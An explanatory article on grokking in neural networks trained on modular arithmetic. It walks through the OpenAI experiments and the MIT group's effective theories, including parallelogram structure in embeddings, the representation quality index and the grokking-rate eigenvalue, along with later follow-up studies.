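# Grokking and Modular Arithmetic: The Effective Theories Developed at MIT

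## What grokking is, and how MIT physicists approached it

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early but starts to get unseen examples right only after many more steps of the same training. Power, Burda and colleagues named the effect in *Grokking* (2022), a paper from OpenAI. The word comes from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who used it for an understanding so complete that the observer merges with the thing observed.

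Grokking is unusual, and it conflicts with the common machine learning practice of stopping training once performance on unseen data no longer improves. Between May 2022 and June 2023, a group at MIT, most of them physicists, wrote three papers about it. The first two offer explanations for the delay in generalization, and the third examines what the network has learned once the delay is over. All three include modular addition.

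### Modular addition as a task

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock face p is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, and 10 + 3 = 1. With p = 5 the whole task fits in a table of 25 cells, shown here with five blanks:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
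| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 |

The filled cells are the training data, which the network learns from. The blanks are the test data, which Power and colleagues call "validation" data. The network never trains on the blanks, so they show whether it has learned the rule. The training fraction here is 20 out of 25, or 80%. A network that only memorized the filled cells would score 100% on them but do no better than chance on the blanks, which is called overfitting. A network that also gets the blanks right is said to generalize.

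A person can fill in the blanks at a glance only because digits are familiar and come in a familiar order. The network, however, receives each number as a separate symbol with no internal structure, as if the table were filled with letters from three alphabets. Power and colleagues printed one of their tables that way so readers could try the task themselves.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each signal from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. In a ReLU network, that function is max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

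A neural network works with numbers, so it represents each symbol as a vector, called an embedding, often with a hundred or more entries. The embeddings start out random and training changes them along with the network's other parameters, so they are a natural place to look for what the network has learned. The network outputs a score, called a logit, for each candidate answer and predicts the candidate with the highest logit. For addition modulo 97 there are 97 candidates, so chance accuracy is about 1%.

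Power and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It takes an equation as a row of symbols and predicts the symbol after the equals sign. Its distinctive part is attention, which gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions (only earlier ones in this model). The network computes the weights from the inputs, so it can multiply one input by another, which a ReLU layer can only approximate.

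Training proceeds by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the logits are from the right answers, and each step nudges every weight w in the direction that lowers the loss on the training data. Weight decay adds a second and cruder pull, towards zero:

w ← w − η(∂ℓ/∂w + γw)

Here ℓ is the training loss, η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and γ is the strength of the decay. AdamW, the optimizer in most of the OpenAI runs, rescales the gradient term but leaves the decay term unchanged. With the usual settings in those runs, η = 0.001 and γ = 1, the decay shrinks every weight by a thousandth at each step. Without gradient updates, a weight would halve in about 700 steps.

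Principal component analysis is a way to look at the embeddings afterwards. It finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two directions preserves as much of the spread as a two-dimensional plot can.

### The OpenAI experiment

Grokking was discovered by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a member of the team went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. The network had been overfitting when the rest of the team last checked it, but automatic tests later showed them that it was answering unseen equations correctly.

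The published experiments covered about a dozen operations, most of them arithmetic modulo 97 and the rest products of permutations. The transformer was small by current standards, with two layers and about 400,000 weights besides the embeddings. Its best-known run was on division modulo 97, where x/y means the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells, and the network trained on half of them, so it had more than 80 weights per training equation and ample capacity to memorize them.

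Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely changed until step 100,000 and reached the same level only near step 1,000,000. Test loss, which also depends on how confident the wrong answers are, rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then began to fall.

That run is an extreme case. Power and colleagues chose its settings to bring out the delay, training the network for ten times their usual number of steps and without weight decay. The lack of weight decay matters for any theory of grokking, because something else must then cause the late generalization, possibly something that has the same effect as weight decay but less directly.

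The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. The OpenAI team measured this on S5, the group of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, whose table has 14,400 cells. Near a training fraction of 25–30%, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. At that rate, five such cuts would make the time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, fell. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together, with little or no grokking. The delay is therefore typical of training sets close to the smallest from which the network can generalize within its training budget.

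This is unusual, because training on less data normally lowers a model's final accuracy. On these tables, final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of training fractions, and only the time to reach it changed.

The network never generalized on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the training time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table. Operations that give the same answer when x and y are swapped tended to need less data than similar operations that don't. Addition and multiplication are nearly the same problem for the network, because it receives only symbols and can't distinguish two tables that differ only in their labels. For example, the powers of 2 modulo 5 are 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat, so multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 5 is equivalent to adding their exponents modulo 4.

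Power and colleagues also tested which interventions help the network generalize. On S5, weight decay helped most, more than halving the number of examples needed compared with most other interventions. Decay towards the network's starting weights instead of zero worked almost as well, so they concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. Noise in the training process also helped, and they guessed that it steers the network into flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect on it. In a preliminary check on S5, a measure of sharpness correlated with test accuracy at about −0.8, which is consistent with their guess but doesn't show whether flatness causes the higher accuracy or is a by-product.

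In another test they corrupted the training data by giving some equations the answers to others. The network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, including the wrong answers, and up to 1,000 corrupted equations made little difference to how well it generalized. One network can evidently hold both memorized exceptions and a general rule. Quanta Magazine reports that a University of Maryland team later saw a different result in a simpler network, which after grokking gave the right answers even for the equations it had first memorized wrongly.

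Finally, Power and colleagues made a two-dimensional plot of the output-layer vectors from a network that had learned modular addition. The numbers appeared in an orderly arrangement, and repeatedly adding 8 traced a path through them. The order was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. The training data did not indicate that the symbols were numbers. Power and colleagues did not work out what calculation the network used this arrangement for.

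### Why a finite table suits the question

A table of modular sums is finite and follows a known rule, which makes generalization easier to study than it is with photographs or text. Nobody can list every possible photograph of a cat, or write down the rule that separates cats from dogs. With modular sums, experimenters can test the network on every case and set the training fraction exactly. From the rule, they can also work out in advance what a good internal arrangement of the symbols would look like, then measure how close the network has come to it.

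Power and colleagues also point out that the experiments need only a single graphics processor. Eric Michaud, one of the MIT group, told Quanta Magazine that the set-up was "a good model organism" for deep learning, as fruit flies are for genetics. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, was more guarded in the same article, calling modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" compared with the tasks that networks now perform. Both remarks seem fair. The table is easy to study because it follows a short, exact rule and has no noise, which is not true of most real data.

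### What physicists mean by an effective theory

An effective theory is a simple law for a few chosen quantities that ignores the underlying details and holds only within limits. Air in a car tyre is an everyday example. One mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules. In principle, one could apply Newton's laws to each, but ComPADRE's *Kinetic theory*, a page for physics students, explains that it is more useful to work with bulk quantities such as temperature and pressure. If the tyre's volume stays fixed, the absolute pressure rises in proportion to the absolute temperature, so without tracking individual molecules, we can calculate that warming the air from 300 to 330 kelvin raises its pressure by a tenth.

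The physicists Roberts and Yaida (2021) proposed the same treatment for neural networks in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, by analogy with the steam engine. Thermodynamics grew out of measurements on engines and was used to improve them long before Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs derived its laws from the motion of molecules. The microscopic laws of a neural network are already known, because people wrote them, but there is no larger-scale explanation of why training ends at one function and not another.

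*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a 2026 paper, argues for a "mechanics" of learning but acknowledges that the methods for training networks still come largely from trial and error.

### The three MIT papers

The first paper, *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022), appeared in May 2022, four months after the OpenAI report. Its authors were Ziming Liu, Ouail Kitouni, Niklas Nolte, Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and Mike Williams, all at MIT's physics department and its Institute for AI and Fundamental Interactions. They asked how networks generalize on such tables at all, why the time they need diverges as the training set shrinks towards a critical size, and under what conditions generalization comes late. Their answer was that generalization depends on the embeddings forming a regular arrangement, which for ordinary addition is built from parallelograms.

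Liu and colleagues built an effective theory in a looser sense than Roberts and Yaida, who begin with the equations of a network of very many neurons and derive its collective behaviour. Liu and colleagues chose the embeddings as the quantities that matter, assumed that the embeddings move so as to lower a simple effective loss, and compared the result with networks they had trained. Their theory therefore has to be judged by how well it matches those networks, much as early thermodynamics had to be judged against experiment. The choice of embeddings fits Liu's slides *physics of AI*, which list a physicist's habits, including picking out the relevant degrees of freedom, ignoring other details, and valuing mental pictures above rigour. Liu also wanted to make grokking seem less mysterious. One slide in Liu (2023), *Physics of deep learning*, a talk given that April, raises the idea that grokking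 might give practitioners hope of networks that eventually generalize by magic, and "No Magic!!!" appears as the answer on the next slide that lists the puzzles.

In October 2022, three of the same six researchers published a second paper, *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022). They asked why generalization lags so far behind overfitting and whether grokking can occur on data other than algorithmic tables. They traced the lag to weights that start too large and shrink too slowly, and they induced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, mostly by starting the network with unusually large weights and giving it little data.

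By then, researchers had begun to study the finished network as well as the delay. Neel Nanda and colleagues had taken apart a small transformer trained on modular addition and found that it placed the numbers on a circle and added their angles, like positions on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (June 2023), Ziqian Zhong and Ziming Liu, with Tegmark and Jacob Andreas, followed up on that result by asking whether networks trained on a well-understood task reliably rediscover the known algorithm for it. Some of their networks did, but others, with much the same design and the same training set, used the circle in a different way.

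## How structured embeddings let a network generalize

To find out how a network can generalize on a table of sums at all, Liu and colleagues replaced the transformer with a much simpler network, which they call the toy model. It computes

(a, b) → Dec(E_a + E_b)

The network looks up the embeddings E_a and E_b, adds them, and passes the sum to a decoder, Dec, which is a plain layered network. Gradient descent adjusts the embeddings and the decoder's weights, but the addition step stays fixed.

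Each answer c has its own target output, Y_c. In the classification version, Y_c is a list of zeros with a 1 in the place for c. In the regression version, it is a random vector drawn once before training. Neither kind of target encodes the order of the numbers, such as 7 coming after 6.

The task is to add two integers from 0 to p − 1, without wraparound. Vector addition gives the same result in either order, so Liu and colleagues count i + j and j + i as one sample, which leaves p(p + 1)/2 samples. For p = 10, there are 55 samples and 19 possible answers, from 0 to 18.

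The toy model adds the embedding vectors of its two inputs, but this doesn't give it the answers, because the vectors start out random. At first, E_2 + E_3 has nothing to do with E_1 + E_4. The design assumes only that the order of the inputs doesn't matter, since a function of two inputs that ignores their order can be written as ρ(φ(x) + φ(y)) for suitable functions φ and ρ. Here φ corresponds to the embedding and ρ to the decoder. Multiplication of positive numbers has this form, for example, because xy = exp(ln x + ln y).

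### Parallelograms and representation quality

Four embeddings form a parallelogram when

E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n

Rearranging gives E_i − E_m = E_n − E_j, so the step from m to i has the same length and direction as the step from j to n. The four points are the corners of a parallelogram, with i and j at opposite corners. In one dimension the parallelogram is flat, and the equation means that i and j have the same midpoint as m and n. Trained embeddings never satisfy the equation exactly, so Liu and colleagues accept any difference between its two sides up to a small threshold δ.

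Parallelograms matter because the decoder receives only the sum of the two embeddings. If two pairs of embeddings have the same sum, the decoder must give them the same output.

That helps only if both pairs have the same answer. A parallelogram joining (1, 2) to (3, 4) would force a single output for 3 and 7. Liu and colleagues therefore define the permissible parallelograms of a set of samples D as the arithmetically correct ones:

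P₀(D) = {(i, j, m, n) : (i, j) ∈ D, (m, n) ∈ D, i + j = m + n}

P₀ on its own refers to the full set of samples. For p = 4 it has three members, which come from 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. For p = 10 it has 70. The representation quality index, or RQI, is the share of these that the learned embeddings actually form:

RQI = |P(R)| / |P₀|

Here R is the list of embeddings, P(R) is the set of permissible parallelograms found in R, and the bars denote the number of members. If the embeddings are evenly spaced on a line, so that E_k = a + kb, every permissible parallelogram is present and the RQI is 1. For random embeddings, the RQI is almost always 0.

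Liu and colleagues illustrate the two cases with p = 11 and two-dimensional embeddings. Both networks they show reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. One had an RQI of 0 and got about 10% of the unseen pairs right, while the other had an RQI of 0.6 and got about 90%.

### Two propositions

Two short proofs connect parallelograms to training. The first shows that if a network has zero training loss, any parallelogram formed by the embeddings of two training pairs, (i, j) and (m, n), is correct.

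1. The decoder receives the same vector for both pairs, so it gives the same output.
2. The training loss is zero, so this output equals both Y_{i+j} and Y_{m+n}.
3. Different answers have different targets, so i + j = m + n. (In the regression version, two random targets could coincide, but the probability is zero.)

The paper states this for any parallelogram, but step 2 uses the training loss on both pairs, so strictly the proof covers only training pairs. An accidental parallelogram with an unseen pair could still be wrong.

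The second proposition goes in the other direction and also assumes that the decoder is injective, meaning it never gives two different vectors the same output. Suppose (i, j) and (m, n) are training pairs with the same sum. Zero training loss means the decoder gives both pairs the same output. Because the decoder is injective, its input must also be the same for both pairs, so E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n and the four embeddings form a parallelogram.

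This argument depends mainly on the decoder being injective. A decoder that isn't can learn to send two unrelated vectors to the same target, which is how a network memorizes. The network with an RQI of 0 had done this, and its training accuracy was still perfect. Real decoders are not strictly injective, since a classifier predicts the same label over whole regions of its input space. Liu and colleagues call a model "ideal" if it has zero training loss and an injective decoder, and they treat this as a limit that trained networks approach to varying degrees.

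### How an unseen pair gets its answer

Suppose (6, 8) is a training pair and (5, 9) is not. The decoder has learned to output Y_14 for the vector E_6 + E_8. If the four embeddings form a parallelogram, E_5 + E_9 equals E_6 + E_8, so the decoder also outputs Y_14 for (5, 9), which is correct.

The parallelogram can follow from other pairs in the training data, although the second proposition can't give it directly because (5, 9) is not among them. If the training data includes (3, 6) and (4, 5), which both sum to 9, an ideal network makes the step from E_5 to E_6 equal to the step from E_3 to E_4. If it also includes (3, 9) and (4, 8), which both sum to 12, the step from E_8 to E_9 equals the step from E_3 to E_4 too. The steps from E_5 to E_6 and from E_8 to E_9 are then equal, so E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8. Liu and colleagues call such a parallelogram implicit. They find implicit parallelograms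 by using linear algebra to check whether a new equation follows from those given by the training pairs.

### Counting equations for p = 6

Liu and colleagues also work through p = 6, where there are 21 samples, to see how few of them determine the whole arrangement. An even line E_k = a + kb has two free quantities, the starting point a and the step b. No training pair can settle these, because shifting or stretching all the embeddings together leaves every parallelogram intact. With six embeddings, an ideal network therefore needs 6 − 2 = 4 independent equations. (In more than one dimension, the same count applies to each coordinate.)

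The equations are easiest to follow through the gaps between neighbours. Let g_k be the gap from E_k to E_{k+1}. The paper's example then looks like this:

| Training pairs | Equation | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) and (1, 3) | E_0 + E_4 = E_1 + E_3 | g_0 = g_3 |
| (1, 5) and (2, 4) | E_1 + E_5 = E_2 + E_4 | g_1 = g_4 |
| (0, 2) and (1, 1) | E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1 | g_0 = g_1 |
| (2, 4) and (3, 3) | E_2 + E_4 = 2E_3 | g_2 = g_3 |

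The four equations make all five gaps equal, so the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line. The paper lists eight samples, but (2, 4) appears twice, so there are seven distinct samples.

Six training pairs are enough to make all the gaps equal. A sum with k training pairs gives k − 1 independent equations, so the three pairs that sum to 4 and the three that sum to 5 give the four equations needed. Five pairs are too few because no sum has more than three pairs, so the four equations must come from at least two sums, and five pairs from two or more sums give at most three equations.

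Evenly spaced embeddings on a line don't guarantee correct answers, though. After training on those six pairs, an ideal network has an RQI of 1, but its training data includes only the targets Y_4 and Y_5. The data doesn't show which output stands for any other sum, such as 7, so the network has no basis for answering the other 15 pairs. Training on the paper's seven pairs does only slightly better. They cover the sums 2, 4 and 6, and the only unseen pair with one of those sums is (2, 2), so the network would get 8 of the 21 pairs right, or 38%.

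To answer every pair correctly, the network needs at least 15 of the 21 samples for training, with one for each of the 11 possible sums and four more to supply the four equations. For p = 10, the minimum is 27 of 55. Liu and colleagues write that a unique line "would result in perfect generalization", but this is true only if every sum also has a training example.

The scheme also fails for modular addition, but for a different reason. If every correct parallelogram existed, the gaps between the embeddings of consecutive numbers would all be equal vectors, including the gap from p − 1 back to 0. Because these p gaps form a closed loop, they must add up to zero, so each gap would be zero. All the embeddings would then coincide, and the network could not tell any numbers apart. A decoder for modular addition therefore has to give the same output for some different vectors. When Liu and colleagues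 trained the toy model on modular addition, the embeddings formed a circle. The researchers used the RQI only for ordinary addition.

### Predicted and measured accuracy

These arguments lead to a test. Once a network has finished training, its embeddings alone should reveal which unseen pairs it will get right. Liu and colleagues count an unseen pair as predictable if it forms a permissible parallelogram with at least one training pair. The predicted accuracy is then

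(training pairs + predictable unseen pairs) / all pairs

They compared this with the measured accuracy on the full set of samples, for p = 10 and one-dimensional embeddings. They varied the training fraction and trained networks from many random starting points. The two accuracies agreed well, though the paper shows this only in a scatter plot, without a measure of fit.

Predicted accuracy is a better guide to generalization than the RQI, because an unseen pair needs only one parallelogram linking it to a training pair, and several are often possible. This helps explain how the two-dimensional network with an RQI of 0.6 could get 90% of unseen pairs right.

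The result is good evidence that parallelograms account for generalization in this network. It is less clear how far this extends, because a decoder that receives a single number has few other ways to find the answer. Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023), in *[Re] "Towards Understanding Grokking"*, wrote their own code for the toy model and reproduced the original findings on which training settings make it generalize. They had to ask the MIT group for details missing from the original paper, such as the decoder's activation function. Their reported results concern the training settings, so they are stronger evidence for the toy model's general behaviour than for the accuracy prediction.

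### Where the measure falls short

Liu and colleagues did not expect the match to carry over easily to embeddings with many dimensions. If the embeddings form a perfect line in one direction and are random in the others, the RQI is close to 0, because a parallelogram requires agreement in every direction. The decoder can still learn to ignore the random directions and answer every pair correctly. Something similar seems to have happened in their transformer, which had 256-dimensional embeddings. When they kept only the first few principal components of its trained embeddings, it could still reach 99% accuracy on modular addition.

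The same difficulty has come up in language models. In a well-known example, the step from "man" to "woman" should match the step from "king" to "queen", so that the four words form a parallelogram. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) describes a search for such shapes that at first found mostly noise. The shapes became much clearer once the researchers removed directions unrelated to meaning. A low RQI in a large network could therefore mean either that the structure is absent or that other directions hide it.

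Trained networks also form fewer parallelograms than ideal networks would. For each training set, Liu and colleagues counted every parallelogram that the data implies, explicitly or implicitly, and treated the total as an upper limit. They assumed that networks form only the structure their training data requires, but acknowledged that this is not a strict argument, since a network with a lucky starting point could exceed the limit. The limit held in their experiments, but most networks fell well short of it.

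For p = 4, Liu and colleagues used a training set of six pairs that implies all three parallelograms, so an ideal network would space its four embeddings evenly along a line. Their trained networks produced every possible arrangement, from the evenly spaced line to no parallelograms, depending on the learning rates and the random initialization. Networks whose embeddings learned ten times faster than the decoder formed more parallelograms than networks whose decoder learned ten times faster.

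In *GenEFT*, Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024) found a comparable shortfall on yes-or-no relations such as "x is greater than y" and "x and y leave the same remainder when divided by 3". They used 30 elements, which gives 900 ordered pairs, and calculated the best accuracy that any learner could reach from a given training set. For example, if the training data shows that a > b and b > c, a perfect learner could infer that a > c. The networks needed somewhat more data than a perfect learner would. The gap was smallest when the decoder was simple and suited to the relation. For "greater than", such a decoder received only the difference between the two embeddings. More complex decoders needed some of the training data to learn that the difference was what mattered.

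### When order matters

The toy model can't handle operations in which order matters, because E_a + E_b equals E_b + E_a. Combining reorderings of three objects is one such operation. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different arrangement from doing the same swaps in reverse order. The six ways to reorder three objects form the group S3, the smallest group in which order matters.

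Liu and colleagues adapted the model by embedding each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices, so the network computes Dec(E_a E_b). Matrix products generally depend on order, and matrices can represent the elements of any group, with matrix multiplication in place of the group's operation. Four elements form a generalized parallelogram when E_a E_b = E_c E_d, again within a small tolerance.

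New parallelograms are harder to derive here. For addition, two existing parallelograms can be enough to imply a new one, as in the example of (5, 9) and (6, 8). With matrices it takes three:

E_a E_d = E_b E_c, E_f E_c = E_e E_d and E_e E_h = E_f E_g together imply E_a E_h = E_b E_g

The new equation follows from rearranging each of the three, assuming the matrices have inverses. The first gives E_b⁻¹E_a = E_c E_d⁻¹, the second shows that this equals E_f⁻¹E_e, and the third shows that this in turn equals E_g E_h⁻¹. Setting the first and last expressions equal gives the result. The second equation is needed because it moves the inverse from the right of a product to the left, which makes no difference when adding.

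Liu and colleagues trained this model on S3, whose full table has 36 entries, and used 3 × 3 matrices as embeddings. This time the predicted accuracy was only a lower bound, because the networks got more unseen pairs right than their parallelograms could explain. The researchers conclude that some other mechanism of generalization must exist, but they don't identify it.

Building in matrix multiplication also gives the network more help than building in vector addition. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied an ordinary one-layer ReLU network trained on S5, with no matrix multiplication built in. They found that its embeddings worked as lookup tables that turned each permutation into entries of a matrix representing it, and that the hidden layer computed the matrix for the product of the two inputs. The network had learned by itself the operation that Liu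 and colleagues built in.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, have since proved a related result for any finite group. In their two-layer network, each neuron almost surely converges to a single irreducible representation, a matrix representation that doesn't split into smaller ones. They trained the network on the complete table, so their theorem describes what it learns but doesn't address generalization to unseen pairs.

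### Changing the embeddings directly

All of the MIT evidence so far comes from comparing embeddings with accuracy after training. A stronger test is to change the embeddings and see whether generalization changes too. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) did this in *Let Me Grok for You* for addition modulo 113, training on 25% of the table. When each number started as an arbitrary separate symbol, the network grokked. When the researchers encoded each number by its position on several circles, the network fitted the training data and generalized at the same time. With general-purpose embeddings from an OpenAI language model, the network still grokked. Binary digits gave steady progress on modular addition but not on modular multiplication, so the embeddings have to suit the task.

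Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, ran a similar test on S5 and other groups. S5 has 120 elements, so each coordinate of the embedding is a list of 120 numbers, or a point in a 120-dimensional space. From the multiplication table alone, they calculated a 16-dimensional subspace that is sufficient for the task. Its dimensions correspond to the 16 entries of the matrix when each permutation is represented as a 4 × 4 matrix. The median network took 64,050 steps to reach 95% test accuracy with ordinary embeddings, but only 150 with embeddings confined to this subspace. Networks with embeddings confined to a random 16-dimensional subspace couldn't even fit the training set.

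Jeong and colleagues also tried the reverse, confining the embeddings to subspaces in which some elements look identical. For example, if the embeddings encode only whether a permutation is even or odd, each answer could be any of 60 permutations, and accuracy can't exceed 1/60. None of the 163 configurations restricted in this way grokked, and their accuracy levelled off at an average of 3% from the ceiling calculated in advance. The researchers point out that this half of the experiment confirms the ceiling but gives little evidence about what causes the delay. That evidence comes from the speed-up, and from a further experiment in which turning the embeddings partway towards the right subspace during training made the networks generalize sooner.

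Their unrestricted networks also generalized before the structure was complete. At the start of training, about 13% of the embeddings' squared size lay in the right subspace, as expected by chance. The median share was 54.5% when test accuracy reached 95%, and 90.5% at the end of training.

Liu and colleagues reported that structure and generalization appeared together in their transformer. In a two-dimensional plot, its embeddings showed no pattern during overfitting, then formed a circle as test accuracy became perfect. They added that structure can be hidden in such plots, and later measurements suggest that some was hidden in this one. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tracked how easily a network's last internal layer separates examples with different answers, on modular addition, S5 and a third task. On unseen examples, between about 5% and 50% of the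 total improvement in separation came before test accuracy began to rise.

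## The effective theory of how structure forms during training

Parallelograms explain which unseen pairs a trained network gets right, but not how the embeddings form them or how long this takes. The true dynamics are complicated because gradient descent changes the embeddings and the decoder together, and each affects the other's next gradient. Liu and colleagues simplified the problem by replacing the training loss with an effective loss that depends only on the embeddings, not the decoder. They assumed that the embeddings move in ways that lower this loss, and compared the predicted motion with networks they had trained.

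### The effective loss

The theory covers ordinary addition. Its starting point is P₀(D), the set of correct parallelograms that join pairs in the training data D. Random embeddings miss each parallelogram equation by some amount, and ℓ₀ is the average of the squared misses:

ℓ₀ = (1/|P₀(D)|) Σ |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|²

The sum runs over all the parallelograms in P₀(D). The effective loss divides this average by the overall size of the embeddings:

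ℓ_eff = ℓ₀ / Z₀, where Z₀ = Σ_k |E_k|²

The embeddings then move downhill:

dE_i/dt = −∂ℓ_eff/∂E_i

Each training step with learning rate η advances the time t by η. The embeddings stop moving once they form every parallelogram in the training data.

Dividing by Z₀ prevents a trivial solution. With ℓ₀ alone, shrinking all the embeddings towards the origin would lower the loss, and at the origin every parallelogram equation holds because both sides are zero. Doubling all the embeddings multiplies both ℓ₀ and Z₀ by four, so ℓ_eff doesn't depend on scale. Its gradient therefore has no component that changes the embeddings' overall size, and Z₀ stays constant.

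The embeddings might still gather at a single point away from the origin. Liu and colleagues avoid this by working with normalized embeddings, which they shift so that the average is zero. If the sum of the embeddings starts at zero, it remains zero, and points that coincide and sum to zero must all lie at the origin. A constant, positive Z₀ rules that out. (The paper says that the sum is conserved from any starting point, but its proof omits a term that vanishes only when the sum is zero. Normalization makes the difference harmless.)

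In a real network, the decoder prevents the collapse. It can't fit the training data if all embeddings are the same, because it would receive the same vector for every pair.

### The grokking rate

Every coordinate of the embeddings obeys the same equations, so one-dimensional embeddings are enough to study the motion. Let R be the list (E_0, ..., E_{p−1}), written as a column. Because ℓ₀ is quadratic in the embeddings, its gradient is linear, and Liu and colleagues write the motion as

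dR/dt = −HR

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ₀, divided by Z₀. This equation ignores the fact that Z₀ also depends on the embeddings. Differentiating the whole fraction gives one more term:

dR/dt = −HR + (2ℓ_eff/Z₀)R

The extra term multiplies every embedding by the same factor, which exactly offsets the shrinkage that −HR causes without changing the arrangement's shape. The simpler equation therefore predicts the same shapes at the same times.

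The eigenvectors of H are patterns of displacement that keep their form as they shrink. A pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), so each eigenvalue is the rate at which one kind of irregularity disappears. Liu and colleagues sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest. The first two, λ_1 and λ_2, are always zero, because shifting or stretching an evenly spaced line leaves all its parallelograms intact.

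The third eigenvalue, λ_3, is the rate at which the slowest remaining irregularity shrinks, so it determines how long the line takes to form. This irregularity falls to 1/e of its starting size, or about 37%, in time 1/λ_3, or 1/(λ_3η) training steps. Liu and colleagues call λ_3 the grokking rate. If λ_3 is zero, at least one irregularity never shrinks, so the training data doesn't determine an evenly spaced line.

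### An example with four numbers

The case p = 4 is small enough to work out by hand. Take the six training pairs (0, 2), (1, 1), (0, 3), (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 2), which contain all three correct parallelograms. If g_0, g_1 and g_2 are the gaps between neighbouring embeddings, the amounts by which the embeddings miss the three equations are the differences between the gaps:

- E_0 + E_2 − 2E_1 = g_1 − g_0
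- E_0 + E_3 − E_1 − E_2 = g_2 − g_0
- E_1 + E_3 − 2E_2 = g_2 − g_1

Averaging their squares and differentiating twice gives

```
              |  2  −3   0   1 |
H = 2/(3Z₀) × | −3   6  −3   0 |
              |  0  −3   6  −3 |
              |  1   0  −3   2 |
```

Multiplying the matrix of whole numbers by the pattern (1, −1, −1, 1) gives six times that pattern, so its eigenvalue is 6 × 2/(3Z₀) = 4/Z₀. For the pattern (1, −3, 3, −1), the factor is ten, so the eigenvalue is 20/(3Z₀). The other two eigenvalues are zero, so λ_3 = 4/Z₀.

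Removing the pair (1, 2) from the training data eliminates the parallelogram from 0 + 3 = 1 + 2, so the average runs over the other two. The slowest pattern is still (1, −1, −1, 1), but its eigenvalue falls to 2/Z₀, so the structure forms half as fast.

The slow pattern makes the first and last gaps unequal. The missing parallelogram corrected this directly, since its equation requires g_0 = g_2. The other two also equalize these gaps, by making both equal to g_1, but more slowly. The final arrangement is the same evenly spaced line with or without the missing parallelogram.

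Other omissions have different effects:

| Pairs left out | Parallelograms left | λ_3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 4/Z₀ |
| (1, 1) | 2 | about 2.8/Z₀ |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 2/Z₀ |
| (1, 1) and (1, 2) | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the one remaining parallelogram makes E_1, E_2 and E_3 evenly spaced, but nothing constrains E_0. If the embeddings have unit variance, then Z₀ = 4. With a learning rate of 0.001, the slowest irregularity then takes 1,000 steps to fall to 37% of its initial size when all six pairs are present, and 2,000 steps when (1, 2) is missing. If (1, 1) is missing too, the irregularity never falls to that level.

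The factor of two depends partly on how the effective loss is defined. If it summed the squared misses instead of averaging them, leaving out (1, 2) would cut the rate to a third.

### Tests with ten numbers

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on addition with p = 10, which has 55 possible samples. They first calculated how often a random training set determines a unique evenly spaced line. The probability rises sharply around a training fraction of 0.4, or 22 samples. They then trained networks and counted the steps until the RQI, the share of correct parallelograms present, exceeded 0.95. The median number of steps also changed abruptly near 0.4. For S3, the group of reorderings of three objects, they found the change near 0.5.

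The critical fraction of 0.4 applies to random training sets, but a carefully chosen set can be much smaller. The five pairs that sum to 8 and the five that sum to 9 are enough to make all nine gaps equal, and these ten samples are 18% of the total.

The threshold also concerns structure rather than accuracy. By the same count as for p = 6, ten embeddings need eight independent equations, so a set of 22 samples that determines the line can include at most 14 of the 19 possible sums. At least five sums would be missing, and the network could not learn their outputs.

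Above the threshold, λ_3 increases on average with the amount of data, so the theory predicts that models trained on more data generalize sooner. This agrees with the OpenAI experiments. Two training sets of the same size can have different values of λ_3, as the table for p = 4 shows, so the theory predicts a range of generalization times for a given size.

The researchers also compared the predicted motion of one-dimensional embeddings with the motion in a trained network. Both sets of embeddings settled into an evenly spaced line after about 3/(λ_3η) steps, by which time the slowest irregularity should have fallen to about 5% of its starting size. The paths agreed only qualitatively. The researchers first rescaled the network's embeddings to zero mean and unit variance, so the comparison doesn't test their overall size.

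The predicted and measured numbers of steps needed to reach an RQI of 0.95 also followed the same downward trend as the data increased, but the values differed. Liu and colleagues suggest that they differ because the theory has no decoder, which amounts to assuming that the decoder learns infinitely slowly.

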